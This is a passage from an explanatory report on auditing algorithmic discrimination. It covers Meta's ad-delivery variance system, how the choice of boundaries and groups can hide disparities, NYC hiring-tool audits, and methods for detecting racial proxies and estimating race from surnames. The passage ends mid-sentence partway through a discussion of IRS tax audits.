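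Meta called this the Variance Reduction System. It started using the system for American housing ads in January 2023 and extended it voluntarily to job and credit ads that October, as Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, describes. It works in four steps:

1. Meta takes everyone who is eligible to see an ad under the advertiser's choices. It works out what share of all the ads shown to these people in the past 30 days went to each group.
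2. Once the ad has been running for a while, Meta works out what share of this ad's showings went to each group.
3. It compares the two sets of shares. Half the sum of the differences, ignoring minus signs, is the "variance", which isn't the usual statistical meaning of the word.
4. If the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, which changes how often the ad wins the automatic auction for space on their screens.

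For example, if men and women should each get 50% of showings, but men get 40% and women get 60%, the variance is half the sum of the two 10-point gaps, or 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and uses BISG to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes.

The part of the system that changes a bid doesn't receive the user's race or gender. It gets the latest group totals and a numerical summary of the user, and predicts which change will bring the totals closer to their targets. Proxies in people's online behaviour had kept the audiences skewed after 2019. The new system uses the same kind of information to reduce the skew, which it can do only because someone measures the totals.

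The settlement set targets for those totals. Of the housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the results for the first reporting period and found that Meta had met the targets. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own.

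### An outside test

The first independent test came two years later. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical, ran for a day and had a budget of $20, but the researchers declared one of them to be a housing ad, which turned the system on. Meta forbids undeclared housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including hair products, golf, university courses and insurance.

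The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, so they could identify viewers' race from Meta's reports of where people saw the ads.

Half of the pairs measured race. In all 18 of these, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. Gender needed less correction, since the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 cases.

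Imana and colleagues didn't know Meta's target shares, so they used the average result of the ads that had the system on, which was 42% Black. This could have made the system look more accurate than it was, because any set of results will be fairly close to its own average. However, they also checked which people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and about 43% of those were Black. The system therefore does seem to have been steering ads towards the right mix.

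It did much less for job and credit ads. The researchers ran the hair-product ad, which would normally go mostly to Black women, under different declarations.

| How they declared the ad | Black share of showings | Difference from the estimated target of 42% |
|---|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Job or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

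Meta said it used the same system for all three categories, but only housing had legally binding targets. The test used one ad and three audiences, so the exact figures may not apply to real job ads. The results still suggest that having binding targets mattered more than having the system.

### What the target left out

A company that has to meet a target may do so without doing much for the people the target was meant to help. Across the 36 pairs, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Researchers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses, while the other group gains nothing.

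The loss was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the campaigns generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Unlike Meta's bid adjustments, this method requires someone to sort people by race and gender before showing them the ad.

The target also counts how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The system covers only gender and race, although the government's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin.

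Meta can also choose which ads miss the target. Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of ads in a sample of about 33,000 political ads accounted for 78.9% of showings. If housing ads followed the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, which would leave most showings uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so.

The most important gap for this report's question is that the system can't correct a skew in the eligible audience, because it compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. If an employer uploads a list that is 90% men, a delivery that is 90% men could count as fair. Meta no longer allows lookalike audiences for housing, job and financial ads, which closes one route to such an audience. But it still lets advertisers use uploaded lists, and Meta's *Version 22.0*, a notice to software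 developers, says the company dropped a plan to restrict some of these lists in the United States. A disparity that Meta prevents in delivery could therefore return through the advertiser's own records.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the Variance Reduction System. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated a month before that date, still restricts targeting by age, gender and location but doesn't mention the system. If Meta has turned it off, the company is again regulating only inputs, the approach that failed in 2019.

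### Why the harm moved

Employers and Facebook both lost information but kept their original goals. Employers still wanted to avoid applicants with criminal records, and Facebook's tool still had to find people who resembled those on a list. Applicants' names and users' online behaviour were good substitutes for the missing information, and neither employers nor Facebook had to check whether the results had changed. Under those conditions, the disparity mostly remained at Facebook and grew in the callback experiment.

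In housing ads after 2023, by contrast, the disparity fell once Meta had to measure it and keep it below a limit, even though the company still wanted clicks and online behaviour still revealed a lot about race. This suggests that the lack of measurement is the condition a regulator can most easily change. Removing the substitutes for the missing information is harder, since an algorithm may have hundreds of them.

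A police force that lost its list of names would probably meet the first condition, because its officers would still want to find likely offenders. It would be less certain to have a good substitute for the list. A crime map would tend to spread the burden to the neighbours of people on the list, as ban the box seems to have spread it to Black men without records. Officers' memory of the names would be a much better substitute. A law that banned the list without requiring the force to publish stops by area and ethnicity would repeat the measurement mistake of 2019.

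Police couldn't copy Meta's system directly, because nobody can adjust an officer's decisions thousands of times a day. But levelling down would be less of a problem for stops than for job ads, because people lose out when they aren't shown a job ad. If police met a limit on disparities by stopping fewer people, nobody would be stopped more than before, and the main drawback would be any crime that the extra stops would have prevented.

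## How the choice of groups and boundaries can defeat a rule

Meta's limit on disparities in housing ads worked because someone measured the results by group. The effect of any such limit depends on which groups and areas are measured. A police force or company that chooses those groups and areas can sometimes meet the limit without changing how it treats anyone.

### One city, several gaps

In the earlier example, group 1 saw 4.8 more patrols a month than group 0 when the calculation used two districts, Riverside and Hillside, but there was no gap when it used the whole city as one area. Now suppose the city has 20 blocks with equal populations, and only one group lives on each block.

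| Blocks | Number of blocks | Monthly patrols on each |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside, group 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Riverside, group 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hillside, group 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Hillside, group 0 | 8 | 1 |

The district averages are still 10 and 2, but group 1 now averages 10.8 patrols and group 0 averages 1.2, a gap of 9.6. Half of that gap comes from the difference between the districts, and the other half from where patrols go inside each district.

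Moving the boundary can also hide the gap without making the districts larger. If the police divide the city into North and South so that each gets half of every row in the table, both districts have an even mix of the two groups and an average of 6 patrols.

| How the police divide the city | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| One area | 0 |
| North and South | 0 |
| Riverside and Hillside | 4.8 |
| 20 blocks | 9.6 |

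Redrawing the areas can change the result even when nothing has changed on the street. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) divides it into a scale effect and a zoning effect. The scale effect comes from using larger or smaller areas, such as blocks instead of districts. The zoning effect comes from drawing a similar number of areas differently, such as North and South instead of Riverside and Hillside.

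Smaller areas don't always show a larger gap. In the earlier example where officers stopped group 0 more, differences within the districts cancelled out the difference between them. If patrols followed that pattern, the gap would be 4.8 by district and 0 by block. The police would then prefer to report by block, and their critics might prefer districts.

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor gave the problem its name in 1979, in a study of Iowa. Across the state's 99 counties, the correlation between the Republican share of the vote and the share of elderly residents was 0.3466. When they merged the counties into six larger districts, the correlation was 0.48 using the congressional districts Republicans had proposed and 0.63 using those Democrats had proposed. They also merged the counties at random into different numbers of zones, 10,000 times for each number, and the correlations varied more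 when there were fewer zones.

*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, repeats the exercise with artificial data on the same map of counties. One pair of variables had a starting correlation of 0.3466. Randomly merging the counties into 45 zones gave correlations between 0.15 and 0.49, and merging them into 10 zones gave correlations between −0.76 and 0.90. This pair had some of the most extreme results in the experiment, but it shows how much someone could change a correlation by choosing among thousands of maps.

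Even a simple average can change with the choice of boundaries. In the data Wong used, about 69% of Washington, D.C.'s residents were non-white. The average non-white share was 72% across the city's census tracts and 56% across its ZIP codes, because a simple average gives a thinly populated area the same weight as a crowded one.

Some geographers don't regard any of this as a problem, since different scales can reflect different processes. They do in the patrol example, where the 4.8 measures how commanders divide patrols between districts and the 9.6 also includes where officers go within them. Both figures are correct, but a force that publishes only the first leaves out half of the burden. Wong knew of no general solution and recommended repeating the analysis with different areas and reporting the range of results. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers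 and Soifer, 2025) similarly proposes checking whether a finding holds across several maps.

### Fair to each group, unfair to the combination

The same trick works with groups of people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) considers a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Suppose a system selects every Black man and every white woman for searches, and nobody else.

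| Share selected | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This system would satisfy a rule that requires equal search rates by race and by sex, even though it searches every Black man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and stress that it can happen by accident.

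A place can be one of the two characteristics. Suppose police searched 20% of group 1 and nobody from group 0 in the north of a city, and did the reverse in the south. Search rates could then be equal between the two groups and between the two halves of the city, but residents of each half would still see officers single out one group.

The table is an extreme case, but Kearns and colleagues found milder violations of the same kind when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in later experiments, common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial differences for combinations of attributes.

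### Auditing thousands of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose that an auditor check a very large number of subgroups instead of a handful. For each subgroup, the auditor takes the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, then multiplies it by the subgroup's share of the population. The result must stay below a fixed tolerance. In the table, Black men are 25% of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

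The multiplication keeps tiny subgroups from producing constant false alarms, but it also gives them less protection. If a subgroup made up 1% of the population and the system selected all of its members, the result would be 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

The number of subgroups rises quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, and 18 produce more than 262,000. When there are many attributes, auditors can't simply check every subgroup, so in practice they have to search for the one that fares worst.

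That search is the same as a well-known machine learning problem. Suppose an auditor uses only protected attributes to predict whom the system selected. If "Black and male" predicts selection well, the auditor has found a subgroup with an unusual selection rate. Finding the worst subgroup therefore amounts to finding the best predictive rule of a given type, even when no rule fits perfectly, which computer scientists call agnostic learning. This is computationally hard in the worst case even for rules that only join attributes with "and", so auditors shouldn't expect a fast method that always succeeds.

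In practice, ordinary tools such as logistic regression often find good rules anyway. Kearns and colleagues used them to build a training method in which a "learner" adjusts the model while an "auditor" looks for the subgroup the model treats worst. They tested it on the Communities and Crime dataset, in which each record describes an American community rather than a person. The resulting models made useful predictions and had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. But even if an auditor finds no subgroup that is treated unfairly, one may still exist.

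Sample size is a different kind of limit. The data needed to estimate the weighted differences grow only in proportion to the number of attributes, but estimating the actual rate for a small subgroup is much harder. If 10,000 people are split evenly among 1,024 combinations of attributes, each combination has about ten people, and a 50% rate among ten people has a margin of error of about 31 points either way.

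Auditors can also gerrymander by defining groups after they see a model's errors. Every imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong, so these auditors can always find an unfairly treated group. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by choosing the family of subgroups in advance and limiting how complicated its definitions can be. The same approach would suit a dispute over police districts, where both sides have a reason to look for a map that favors them.

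### Testing many maps

An audit of spatial fairness, meaning whether a model treats places equally, can miss a local cluster of negative decisions depending on how the auditor draws boundaries. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example of a model whose negative decisions cluster in one small hotspot. An auditor who splits the map into two large cells misses the hotspot because the cell containing it also contains many ordinary points. That cell's rate of negative decisions is about 57%, close to the rate for the whole map.

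The usual response is to repeat the test with grids of different sizes and positions, then combine the evidence. A grid that fits the hotspot will show it clearly even if the others don't. This makes it much harder to hide a disparity by choosing one favourable map.

An auditor who combines results from 1,000 areas should expect about 50 to look unfair by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even in a city with no disparity. Neighbouring places also tend to resemble each other, which *Spatial Fairness* (2024) identifies as another obstacle. Standard tests assume independent observations, but ten adjoining blocks with heavy patrols may all reflect one decision by one commander. An auditor who counts them as ten separate findings will be too confident.

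### When a place is one household

A rule that covers persons but not places, and sets no minimum size for a place, can also be evaded more simply, by making the places smaller.

Consider again the hypothetical force that had to give up its list of 400 people in a district of 8,000. It could switch to one of these maps:

- **The whole district.** Only 5% of the people it covers were on the list.
- **Apartment buildings with 50 residents each.** If the 400 live in 40 of the buildings, the map marks 2,000 people, and 20% of them were on the list.
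- **Households.** If the 400 live in separate households with an average of 2.5 people, the map marks 1,000 people, and 40% were on the list.
- **One-person households.** If all 400 live alone, the map marks exactly the same people as the list did.

As the units shrink, the score for a place becomes a score for a person and anyone who shares the address. A family map of this kind could be worse than the list, because it would add 600 relatives and flatmates whom the police had no reason to watch. This loophole is hypothetical, and a court might well treat a household score as a personal one. A rule could also close the loophole by requiring each place to contain a minimum number of people.

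### What a minimum of 2,000 people achieved

Google tried a minimum group size in advertising with its Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. The system was meant to replace third-party cookies, the files that let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. Each week, FLoC would use a Chrome user's browsing to place them in a cohort of people with similar habits, and advertisers would see only the cohort's number. In a 2021 trial, Google required at least 2,000 users per cohort, which produced 33,872 cohorts, according to *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022).

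Even a large cohort can reveal a sensitive trait. If all 2,000 members have visited a website about a rare disease, the cohort's number reveals that about each of them. Google therefore ran a second check. It blocked any cohort whose rate of visits to a sensitive category of website, such as medical, religious or political sites, was more than 10 percentage points above the general rate. This removed about 2.3% of cohorts.

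Google didn't run the check for race, although its advertising policies listed race as a sensitive category. Berke and Calacci ran it, using a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices whose owners had reported their household's race and income. They rebuilt Google's algorithm, formed cohorts in 520 samples that matched the US population, and counted how many cohorts exceeded the 10-point limit for at least one racial or income group.

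The result was no higher than chance, which surprised the researchers because the groups' browsing habits differed significantly. Perhaps the differences were too small to shape the cohorts, or the algorithm grouped people by interests unrelated to race. The algorithm may also have been bad at grouping people by anything, in which case its poor performance protected privacy and a better algorithm could have leaked more.

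The test also had limits. Because the samples were small, Berke and Calacci mostly used a minimum cohort size of about 30, far below Google's 2,000. They looked only for large imbalances, so a cohort that was 20% Black instead of 13% would have passed. An advertiser who avoided many such cohorts could still have skewed an audience.

FLoC failed more clearly at hiding individuals. Users got a new cohort each week, and a tracker could record the sequence. In the researchers' data there were about 100 cohorts a week, each with at least 2,000 members. Over four weeks, that allows roughly 100 million possible sequences, but the data contained only 305,312 samples of browsing. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four. Adding users while keeping the minimum at 2,000 made this worse, because it created more cohorts and so more possible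 sequences. Google cancelled FLoC in 2022 with little explanation.

Maps have a similar weakness if their boundaries change. Suppose a police force reports 100 stops in an area of 1,000 people, then redraws the area to leave out one house and reports 96 stops for the same period. Both areas meet any reasonable minimum size, but anyone can subtract one total from the other and learn that the people in the house accounted for four stops.

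A minimum size would help against household maps, but a place score could still carry information about race, because almost everyone on a street of 2,000 people can belong to one racial group. Someone would have to check who lives there, as Google checked which websites its cohorts visited.

### A good total after a bad test

American employment law has dealt with one version of this problem. In 1978 Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted permanent jobs as welfare supervisors. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Connecticut v. Teal*, published by FindLaw, 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, which was about 68% of the pass rate for white candidates. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio under 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees who had failed the test sued.

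More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from those who had passed. It promoted 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). The state argued that this final result, its "bottom line", was a complete defence.

The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting 11 other people didn't make up for excluding a Black candidate with an unjustified test. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required, but not by citing overall promotion figures.

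Teal and her colleagues used group figures to show that the test was discriminatory. In his dissent, Justice Powell thought it inconsistent to let them choose the stage at which to compare the groups and then stop the employer from comparing the same groups at the end. That is a good point, but the majority's answer is more convincing for someone eliminated by a pass-fail test, because no later stage can help that person.

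That answer also limits the ruling. Powell suggested that employers could still rely on the bottom line if they considered several measures together and no single one excluded anybody. Many hiring algorithms work this way. An employer could take a test that Black candidates fail more often, give it a heavy weight in a combined score, and argue that the test was no longer a barrier.

Federal agencies had been more lenient than the Court. Under their guidelines, they would not usually act against one part of a hiring process if the whole process had no adverse impact. This was an enforcement policy, not a view of the law, and rejected candidates could still sue. But a regulator that looks only at overall results will bring few cases about individual steps.

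### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to the hiring tool itself. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. The groups include combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so the audit would detect a system that selected only Black men and white women.

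Another gap in the city's rules is that an audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a small employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. A larger employer's version selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women. Together they select 31% of men and 29% of women, a ratio of 0.94. The small employer can publish the combined ratio if it contributed its own data to the audit.

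An auditor may also leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people. The auditor has to explain the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could work out the missing ratio. The exception has a sound statistical reason, but combined groups are the most likely to fall below 2%.

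Employers have the most freedom in deciding whether Local Law 144 applies to them. It covers a tool only if they rely solely on its output, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that describes a score as one factor among several may need no audit. An employer that does get one must publish the results but needn't achieve any particular ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply.

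Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also not have used such tools, or have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which.

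In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

These studies show weak compliance and enforcement, but not that any employer pooled its data to hide a bad ratio or reduced a tool's official weight to avoid an audit. The rules allow both, and an employer that did either would leave little evidence on its website.

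### What makes a rule easy to game

The risk is greatest when the organisation that must follow the rule also draws the boundaries. A police force that had to keep its patrol gap small would prefer to compare North with South rather than Riverside with Hillside. A Danish housing company's report on how an estate was supposed to avoid a stricter classification comes closer to documented gaming than anything in the New York studies.

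Whoever makes the choice has an advantage if they have already seen the results. Connecticut knew its pass rates and knew about the lawsuit when it made its promotions. A regulator can remove this advantage by fixing the areas and groups in advance, for example by using census areas that the police don't control. The force could still move patrols within a fixed area, so the number of levels it has to report also matters. If the force in the example published only district averages, nobody outside it could calculate the gap of 9.6.

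Publishing everything by block would create the privacy problem that Google ran into, because a table of stops by ethnicity on a small block could identify the people stopped. A police force could instead give the detailed records to an independent auditor and publish the gap at each level.

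## Audit methods: detecting proxies for race in place-level and group-level models

An auditor with a police force's detailed records still has to decide what to test. The auditor can check whether a model's data reveal people's race, whether the model uses that information, and whether its results differ between groups without a good reason. A crime map can fail any one of these tests and pass the others.

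### Whether the data reveal race

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test that needs no access to the model. The auditor removes race from the data the model uses, then trains a separate program to predict race from what remains. If every such program fails to predict race, no model that uses only the remaining data can treat racial groups very differently.

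The test measures failure by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. Random guessing gives 50%. In a city where 95% of people are white, a program that labels everyone white is wrong only 5% of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50% because it is wrong about everyone in the minority.

Feldman and colleagues connect this to the American 80% guideline, under which a hiring process looks suspect if the minority's selection rate is less than 80% of the majority's. Suppose an employer hires 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants. Someone who guessed that everyone hired belonged to the majority, and everyone rejected to the minority, would be wrong about 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. The balanced error rate would be 45%. In general, if β is the minority's selection rate, any process that breaks the guideline makes it possible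 to predict race with a balanced error rate of at most:

1/2 − β/8

If the best available program can't predict race from the other data with an error rate below 45%, the auditor can clear every process that hires 40% of minority applicants. In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, three standard kinds of model met the four-fifths guideline on every dataset that had passed this test.

The test is weak when selection is rare. At hiring rates of 4% and 5%, the threshold is a balanced error rate of 49.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Feldman and colleagues note that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire, which lowers their selection rate. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a process can break the guideline with a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 50%.

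For crime maps, the opposite problem is more common, because almost every map fails the test. In the hypothetical city, where group 1 makes up 80% of Riverside and 20% of Hillside, guessing people's group from their district gives a balanced error rate of 20%. That is below the formula's threshold, which is never less than 37.5%, so every map of this city fails, including one that sends the same patrols to both districts. A failure shows only that a model could discriminate using these data.

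An auditor could try to predict race from the map's scores instead of its inputs. A map with equal scores would then pass. But the auditor could predict race exactly as well from scores of 6.1 and 5.9 as from scores of 10 and 2, although the gap between the groups is 0.12 patrols a month in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

The 80% guideline also needs care when the outcome is a burden. If officers treat neighbours alike, they stop 8.4% of group 1 and 3.6% of group 0. An auditor who counts *not* being stopped as the favourable outcome compares 91.6% with 96.4% and gets a ratio of 0.95, which passes easily even though officers stop group 1 at 2.3 times the rate of group 0.

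### Whether the model uses a proxy

Anupam Datta and colleagues, in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), search a model for any component that is associated with race and also influences the result. A component can be a single input or an intermediate value the model calculates. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the component's value with values from other, randomly chosen cases, holds everything else fixed and measures how much the result changes.

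The test flags a component as a proxy only if it both indicates who lives on a street and affects the scores. Suppose a crime map's data include the share of rented homes, which is much higher in Riverside. If the map gives that input no weight, swapping it changes nothing, so the map isn't using it as a proxy. The distance to the nearest fire station might change the scores a great deal but indicate nothing about who lives on a street, so it isn't a proxy either.

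Checking combinations matters because two harmless-looking inputs can form a proxy together. For example, if group 1 mostly rents and stays for decades, while group 0 is a mix of short-term renters and long-term owners, neither renting nor length of residence would reliably identify group 1, but the two together would. In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues extended the method to linear regression with an algorithm that searches all weighted combinations of inputs. They tried it on data from Chicago's Strategic Subject List and on the Communities and Crime dataset.

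The proxy-use test requires access to the model, which a software company may refuse to give. The auditor also has to choose how strong an association with race and how large an influence on the model's output should count as proxy use. A model with hundreds of weak proxies might pass because each one falls below both thresholds.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes a related test of whether a model's predictions would change if someone changed the proxy and its effects followed. Deleting the proxy from the inputs is enough to prevent such a change if the proxy doesn't affect any other input. Postcodes rarely meet that condition. Living in a heavily patrolled district makes a person more likely to have an arrest record, so a model that uses arrest records still responds to where people live, even without the postcode.

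When applied to a crime map, the proxy-use test will usually flag the count of past crimes. In a segregated city that count is associated with race, and it influences the scores because the map is designed to follow it. The test doesn't show whether the police are responding to burglaries or to their own earlier patrols. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt an input that the organisation legitimately needs, but someone has to decide which inputs qualify.

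### Who decides what counts as risk

Another test compares outcomes across groups after adjusting for legitimate differences in risk. The result can depend almost entirely on which differences the auditor accepts as legitimate. Suppose Riverside and Hillside have these crime records per 1,000 residents.

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries reported by residents | 30 | 15 |
| Drug offences discovered by police | 70 | 5 |
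| All recorded crime | 100 | 20 |
| Monthly patrols each resident sees | 10 | 2 |

If the audit counts all recorded crime, Riverside has five times as much crime and five times as many patrols as Hillside, so the adjusted gap is zero. If it counts only residents' reports, Riverside should get twice Hillside's patrols, or 8 against 4. The gap between the groups would then be 2.4 patrols a month instead of the actual 4.8, which leaves half of the actual gap unexplained.

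I don't think statistics can settle which version is right. Counting the drug offences lets the police justify patrols with records that the patrols produced. Leaving them out ignores any real difference in drug dealing that Riverside's residents may want the police to address. The organisation that builds the model usually decides, by choosing what it should predict. A legislature can set the standard in advance, or a court can reject the organisation's choice later. An auditor should at least publish the gap under each reasonable definition.

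The auditor also has to know people's race. Police in England and Wales and in California record the ethnicity or perceived race of people they stop, but many organisations hold no such data. American lenders cannot legally collect race data for credit cards, car loans or student loans, and the federal tax agency doesn't ask for it. Auditors therefore often estimate race from names and addresses.

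### Estimating race from a surname and an address

BISG, the method Meta used for its ads, starts with the racial mix of the place where a person lives and updates it using the person's surname. For two groups, the formula is:

P(group 1 | surname, place) = P(surname | group 1) × P(group 1 | place) / [P(surname | group 1) × P(group 1 | place) + P(surname | group 0) × P(group 0 | place)]

Suppose 6 in every 1,000 members of group 1 have a certain surname, compared with 2 in every 1,000 members of group 0. For someone with that surname in Riverside, the probability of belonging to group 1 is:

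(0.006 × 0.8) / (0.006 × 0.8 + 0.002 × 0.2) = 0.0048 / 0.0052 = 92%

For someone with the same surname in Hillside, the estimate is 0.0012 / 0.0028, or 43%. Changing only the address moves the estimate by almost 50 percentage points.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explains that BISG assumes surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails if, for example, Vietnamese and Indian Americans, who share a census category, tend to live in different neighbourhoods. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, so BISG's errors are strongly correlated with race.

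BISG is nevertheless the standard method in the United States. Its use elsewhere is limited because few other countries have a table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that uses lists of names associated with each group instead of a full table.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates American lenders, used BISG estimates in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

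### Errors that follow the map

BISG has a particular weakness in audits of place-based systems because it infers race partly from where people live, which also determines their score. Its errors about race therefore tend to correlate with the outcomes the auditor is comparing.

The problem is easiest to see when surnames carry no information, so everyone in Riverside has an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 and everyone in Hillside has a 20% probability. An auditor can calculate a gap from these probabilities in two ways. One is to treat everyone above a cut-off, such as 50%, as a member of group 1. The other is to weight each person by their probabilities, so that a Riverside resident counts as 0.8 of a person in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. The table shows the results of both methods for the three patterns of police stops used earlier.

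| Officers' behaviour | True gap in points | Estimate with a cut-off | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treat neighbours alike | 4.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| They stop group 1 more | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| They stop group 0 more | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

The cut-off only compares Riverside with Hillside. It counts group 0's Riverside residents, who live with heavy policing, as members of group 1, and it counts group 1's Hillside residents as members of group 0. Weighting gives the same estimate as the neighbourhood model because it makes the same assumption. Neither estimate changes with what the officers do within a district.

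Informative surnames would reduce these errors but not remove them. In 2019, Jiahao Chen and colleagues traced the bias to how lending decisions, location and race depend on one another. According to Kallus and colleagues, Chen's team worked out conditions that determine whether the estimated disparity will be too high or too low, and found that results based on a cut-off were very sensitive to the analyst's choice of cut-off. Earlier mortgage studies, which had applicants' true race, had found that using guessed race tended to exaggerate the disparity.

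Weighting does work if the auditor wants to measure only the racial gap in exposure to a crime map's scores. Neighbours in the same map area get the same score, so there is no difference between them to miss, as long as the probabilities come from areas at least as small as the map's.

### Bounds without knowing anyone's race

Kallus and colleagues proved that an auditor without race data can't determine a disparity exactly, even with unlimited records, unless the proxies perfectly predict race or the outcome, or the auditor makes further assumptions. They calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data. Their method applies limits like Duncan and Davis's to each combination of proxy values, such as a surname and a postcode, and averages the results.

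If 100 people in Riverside share the surname from the earlier example, about 92 belong to group 1 and 8 to group 0. If police have stopped 10 of the 100, that total is consistent with very different stop rates for the two groups. If all 10 belonged to group 1, its stop rate was 10.9% and group 0's was zero. If the 10 included all 8 members of group 0, that group's rate was 100% and group 1's was 2.2%.

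Kallus and colleagues tried this on American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated decisions from a random sample of 14,903 applications and used the full set to link race to county and income. Every range contained the true disparity, but all were wide and included zero, so an auditor couldn't have told which group lenders favoured. The data were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't test surnames, which would have narrowed the ranges. In a second test, on doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race very well and the ranges were narrow.

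In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), Cory McCartan and colleagues propose BIRDiE, a method that gives a single estimate of a disparity. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Differences in outcomes between surnames can then reveal differences between races.

For example, suppose officers in Riverside stop 11% of group 1 and 6% of group 0, but the auditor doesn't know this. People with the surname from the earlier example have a 92.3% probability of belonging to group 1, and police stop 10.6% of them. For people with another surname, more common in group 0, the probability is 57.1% and the stop rate is 8.9%. The first surname's probability is 35.2 points higher, and its stop rate is 1.76 points higher before rounding. Dividing 1.76 by 0.352 gives 5 points, the true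 difference between the groups' stop rates.

This recovers the difference between neighbours that neither version of BISG in the table could detect. But it works only if police have no other reason to treat one surname differently. If officers keep returning to a few families they know, and those families share a surname that is common in group 1, BIRDiE would attribute the extra stops to the group as a whole. That could easily happen in a small district, especially one where the police used to keep a list of names.

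### Tax audits that never used race or address

The most thorough audit of this kind, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, and the government has said that the agency doesn't consider race or place of residence when it selects returns to audit.

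The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with a version of BISG that adds first names and uses census block groups, which typically hold 600 to 3,000 people. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways:

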